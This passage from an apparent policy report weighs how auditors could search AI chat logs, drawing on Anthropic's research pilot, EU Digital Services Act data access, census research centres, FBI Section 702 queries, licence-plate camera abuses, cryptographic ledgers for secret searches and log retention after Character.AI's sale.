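| METR | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it redacted descriptions of misuse only when they explained how users got around its safeguards, and that it gave the researchers a brief reason for each redaction. The Oxford figure excludes one question. Anthropic withdrew all of that question's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading.

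These are small shares, and Anthropic published exactly what the researchers received. But Anthropic's own Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what to release. That is tolerable in a study of how people feel while using Claude. In an investigation of a fault in Claude, 2% of clusters could contain most of the evidence, and the company could remove them by citing confidentiality. A regulator would need someone independent to see the redacted clusters and decide whether the redactions were justified.

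The pilot was also too slow for an investigator with 4,000 people at risk. The partnerships began in February 2026, and only the Stanford group had finished its write-up when Anthropic published its account in August. Anthropic calls the process resource-intensive and hasn't yet decided whether it can expand it.

The privacy reviews caused much of the delay and also made the results less reliable. Anthropic's own researchers reword a question many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where people chat more casually than they do with Claude, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. An auditor could reduce this problem by testing questions on artificial conversations that show something like the suspected fault.

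When a study with its research tool reveals policy violations, Anthropic also gives the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. Safety staff have a version of the tool that can trace results to accounts, so a research finding could lead them to search for the people behind it. A custodian should decide in advance whether to allow such searches, and tell users.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

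Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, stops companies from choosing which researchers get their data. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two routes open to researchers. Under Article 40(12), they can ask the company directly for public data, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets them and their project, and can then require the company to provide data that isn't public.

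One chatbot, ChatGPT, now falls under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Bing. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

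It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the declared figure counts people who use the search function, and that many conversations never involve a web search. They see a case for treating the rest of the chatbot as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the point. If the dosage error appeared in ordinary chats as well as in web search answers, researchers might get data on only some of the 4,000 affected users.

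Vetted researchers may request data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to public health, or to judge how well the company deals with them. Studying a pattern of dangerous medical advice would probably qualify, but checking what happened to one person would not. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously threaten security or confidential information, but the regulator decides.

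Few people have used the vetted route so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them. PPC Land reports that researchers in Germany had withdrawn six of the eight applications submitted by the end of 2025. These figures come from the scheme's first months, so they are better evidence of a slow start than of lasting failure.

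Coimisiún na Meán is the deciding regulator for ChatGPT because OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland. It will see every vetted request for ChatGPT data, so it is a natural holder for a shared privacy budget, although the law doesn't require one.

### Secure research centres

Statistical agencies have let outsiders study confidential records for decades. The US Census Bureau does this through its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms mostly at universities. Researchers propose a project, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of secrecy. Breaking the oath is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Researchers work with individual records from which staff have removed names, on a system that prevents them from taking data out themselves. Before releasing any table, staff check whether it could reveal someone, including through differencing.

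| | Anthropic's pilot | Article 40(4) | Research centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Groups that Anthropic chose | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Approved researchers under oath |
| Who approves the study | Anthropic | The national regulator | The statistical agency |
| What researchers see | Descriptions and counts of clusters | Whatever the regulator's decision specifies | Individual records without names |
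| Who checks results before they leave | Anthropic | Depends on the terms of access | Agency staff |

A research centre would suit question C best of the three. Unlike Anthropic's partners, an auditor who can read the conversations would notice if Claude or another model had sorted them wrongly. The threat of prison also gives the auditor a personal reason to be careful.

However, removing names protects census records much better than it protects transcripts, and an auditor might still recognise someone in a transcript. The model also depends on a neutral host. The Census Bureau has little reason to care what an economist finds about wages, but an AI provider that ran the room could watch which conversations the auditor opened and work out what the investigation was about. A regulator or university should therefore run the centre, and it should hold a sample of the log rather than the whole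 log.

### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act provides evidence of how officials behave when they can search a log. It lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. The FBI can search its share of the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. The Record reports that in past years the FBI searched for people including defendants from the January 6 attack on the Capitol, people linked to the 2020 George Floyd protests, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

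A law passed in April 2024 tightened the rules. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, FBI staff must now:

- complete training every year
- actively choose to include Section 702 data in a search, which earlier could happen by default
- write down a reason before searching for an American
- get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer first

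The Justice Department must then audit every such search within 180 days. FBI leaders initially let only lawyers approve these searches, and have so far decided against letting other supervisors do so.

| Year to November | FBI search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from The Record and the others from ODNI. They count each search term once, however often staff used it. They can also overstate the number of Americans, because the FBI counts all 50 terms in a batch of 50 even if only one concerns an American.

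The 2024 law can't explain most of the fall, because the count had already dropped by 98% between 2021 and 2023. ODNI says the law partly wrote down steps the FBI had already taken on its own. The 2021 figure was also unusual because about 1.9 million of the terms came from searches for potential victims of foreign hackers. The new rules are a more plausible explanation for the further 90% drop between 2023 and 2024. ODNI attributes the low numbers since then largely to technical controls, policy and the caution of individual staff.

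The results of reviews matter more than a drop in the number of searches, because fewer searches aren't necessarily more lawful. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI was "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025). But the review covered only one year, and the inspector general would not say the problems were "entirely in the past" (CQ-Roll Call, 2025).

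A few months later, press reports raised the possibility that the counts were incomplete. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group critical of the programme, relays these reports, which concern a classified court opinion from 2026. The FBI had reportedly been using a filtering tool to find Americans' messages without following the 2024 rules, after the Justice Department had shut down a similar tool. The National Security Agency and the CIA reportedly had such tools too. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer them, but it is hard to know what that means while the opinion is secret. If the reports are right, people outside the government can't tell how much of the fall was real.

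The rules applied to queries, but staff could apparently get the same information by filtering a list. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by requiring approval to search for a named user while letting any engineer filter a fault-investigation dashboard by account number. The safer design records each access in the database itself, whichever tool the request comes from, and requires approval for anything that narrows the results to one person.

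Searches that find nothing also need to be recorded. The Record reports that only about 28% of the FBI's searches in 2025 returned any data. ODNI argues that an empty result can be useful because it may clear someone of suspicion. An empty result therefore also answers question E, since finding that a woman never asked about misoprostol reveals something about her.

### Police searches of licence-plate cameras

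Many US police departments use Flock Safety cameras, which photograph passing cars and store the plate, place and time. Departments can share their cameras, so one officer can search a national network in seconds. The system records who searched and the reason they typed.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, including some in states where abortion is legal. The reason entered in the search log was that she had had an abortion, but the sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The case became public because an officer had typed the real reason into the log and reporters had obtained a copy.

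In 2023, the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend's car 164 times, and her new boyfriend's as well. Being asked for a reason did not stop him, since he entered false ones. Someone who compared the searches could still have noticed that one officer kept looking up the same two cars.

The custodian of an interaction log can copy that check. Reviewers could look for staff who search for the same person repeatedly, search at odd hours, or open records unrelated to their assigned cases. They should also pick some searches at random and ask for the case file, since looking for patterns won't catch someone who looks up a neighbour only once.

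The FBI's searches and the licence-plate cases show that officials with a legitimate search tool have used it on people they had no good reason to look up, including former partners, and that a written reason is weak protection unless someone checks it. The cases can't be used to estimate how often people would misuse an AI log, because careful offenders are less likely to appear in the news. AI companies may also have stricter managers than a small-town police force, or fewer staff with access.

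Outsiders are also much less likely to expose misuse at an AI company. Reporters could get the licence-plate logs because US public records laws cover police departments, but those laws generally don't cover a private company's record of its own employees' searches. A regulator that wants outside scrutiny would have to make publication a condition of access.

### Counting secret searches in public

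Publishing every search would alert suspects and embarrass the people searched for. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) describe a way for the public to count secret searches and check that each had approval, without learning whom they concerned. They designed it for US court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders to keep them secret for a time, then forget to unseal them.

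Their system uses a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit. It also uses commitments, like those that hide the custodian's bits in Biswas and Cormode's protocol, and zero-knowledge arguments, which prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. An order passes through three steps:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
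2. The police send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request, with a proof that it matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.

When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and show the order. If the judge has changed a word of the order, it won't match the commitment. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 after forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, a forged order would have had no matching entry from a judge.

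Judges can also publish totals without telling one another how many orders they issued. Each judge splits the number into random pieces that add up to it and sends each piece to a different server. Suppose three judges issued 4, 7 and 2 orders:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 31 | −50 | 23 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | −12 | 44 | −25 | 7 |
| Judge 3 | 8 | 17 | −23 | 2 |
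| Sum | 27 | 11 | −25 | 13 |

Each server sees one column and publishes only its sum. The three sums add up to 13, the correct total, and no server can work out any judge's number from its own column. Real systems draw the pieces from a much larger range. Frankle and colleagues propose using twelve servers, one for each regional appeals court, and the numbers stay secret as long as at least one server is honest. In their tests, the servers added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. Questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders took much longer, tens of minutes for large groups.

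For an interaction log, an independent reviewer could take the judge's place. The reviewer would post a commitment to each approved record look-up, the auditor to each request, and the custodian to each answer. The public could then see, for example, that auditors opened 312 records in a quarter and that the reviewer had approved each one. Frankle and colleagues warn that where totals are small, as in a quiet district, one new entry could tip off a criminal, and they suggest posting under the name of a whole region instead of a single judge.

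The system can't detect a search if both sides agree to keep it off the ledger, as Frankle and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on judges to catch this later, when the police present the data as evidence. This is a serious gap for AI logs, because most searches by a provider's own staff involve no second party and never reach a court. The provider could close much of this gap by keeping the log encrypted and letting protected hardware release a record only after the request appears on the ledger. It would still have to make sure no readable copy existed elsewhere.

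In 2018 the system was a proof of concept, and MIT News reported that its designers were exploring a prototype with federal judges. The mathematics requires little enough computation to be practical, but getting courts, police and companies to post to the same ledger is likely to be harder.

### How long to keep the log, and who inherits it

The dosage error lasted five weeks, so a service that deletes conversations after 30 days would have lost the earliest affected ones before the error ended. But if it kept conversations for six months instead, a theft, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose about six times as many.

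One compromise is to keep the default retention period short and freeze only the relevant conversations once someone finds a fault. The custodian would run search D, set aside the 4,000 affected users' conversations and let the rest expire. The freeze should have an end date, which someone outside the company can extend if the investigation isn't over.

The custodian should keep the record of who searched the log longer than the conversations, because misuse may surface only years later. This record also needs protection, since an entry showing that an employee searched for a named woman and misoprostol reveals nearly as much as her conversation would. The custodian could encrypt the names and let only the reviewers read them.

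The custodian that made all these promises can be replaced. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale of its users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the result, Character.AI said that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

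A new owner may already hold other information about the same people, which makes their conversations easier to link to them. It may also have no agreement with the auditors who used the log before. The answers that the old owner published still count against the same users' privacy budget, so the buyer should not start a fresh one, and the record of past queries and their ε values has to pass to it along with the log. The safest course is to write these terms into the original agreements with auditors and regulators, and to ask the court to make them a condition of any sale.

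Leaving out their data protects children from the buyer, but it could also deprive investigators of evidence. Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and the buyer won't receive the conversations most relevant to such cases. If the old company deletes them when it closes, nobody can examine those children's exchanges with its models. A court could avoid this by having an independent party hold the relevant records under seal until the lawsuits end, and then destroy them.
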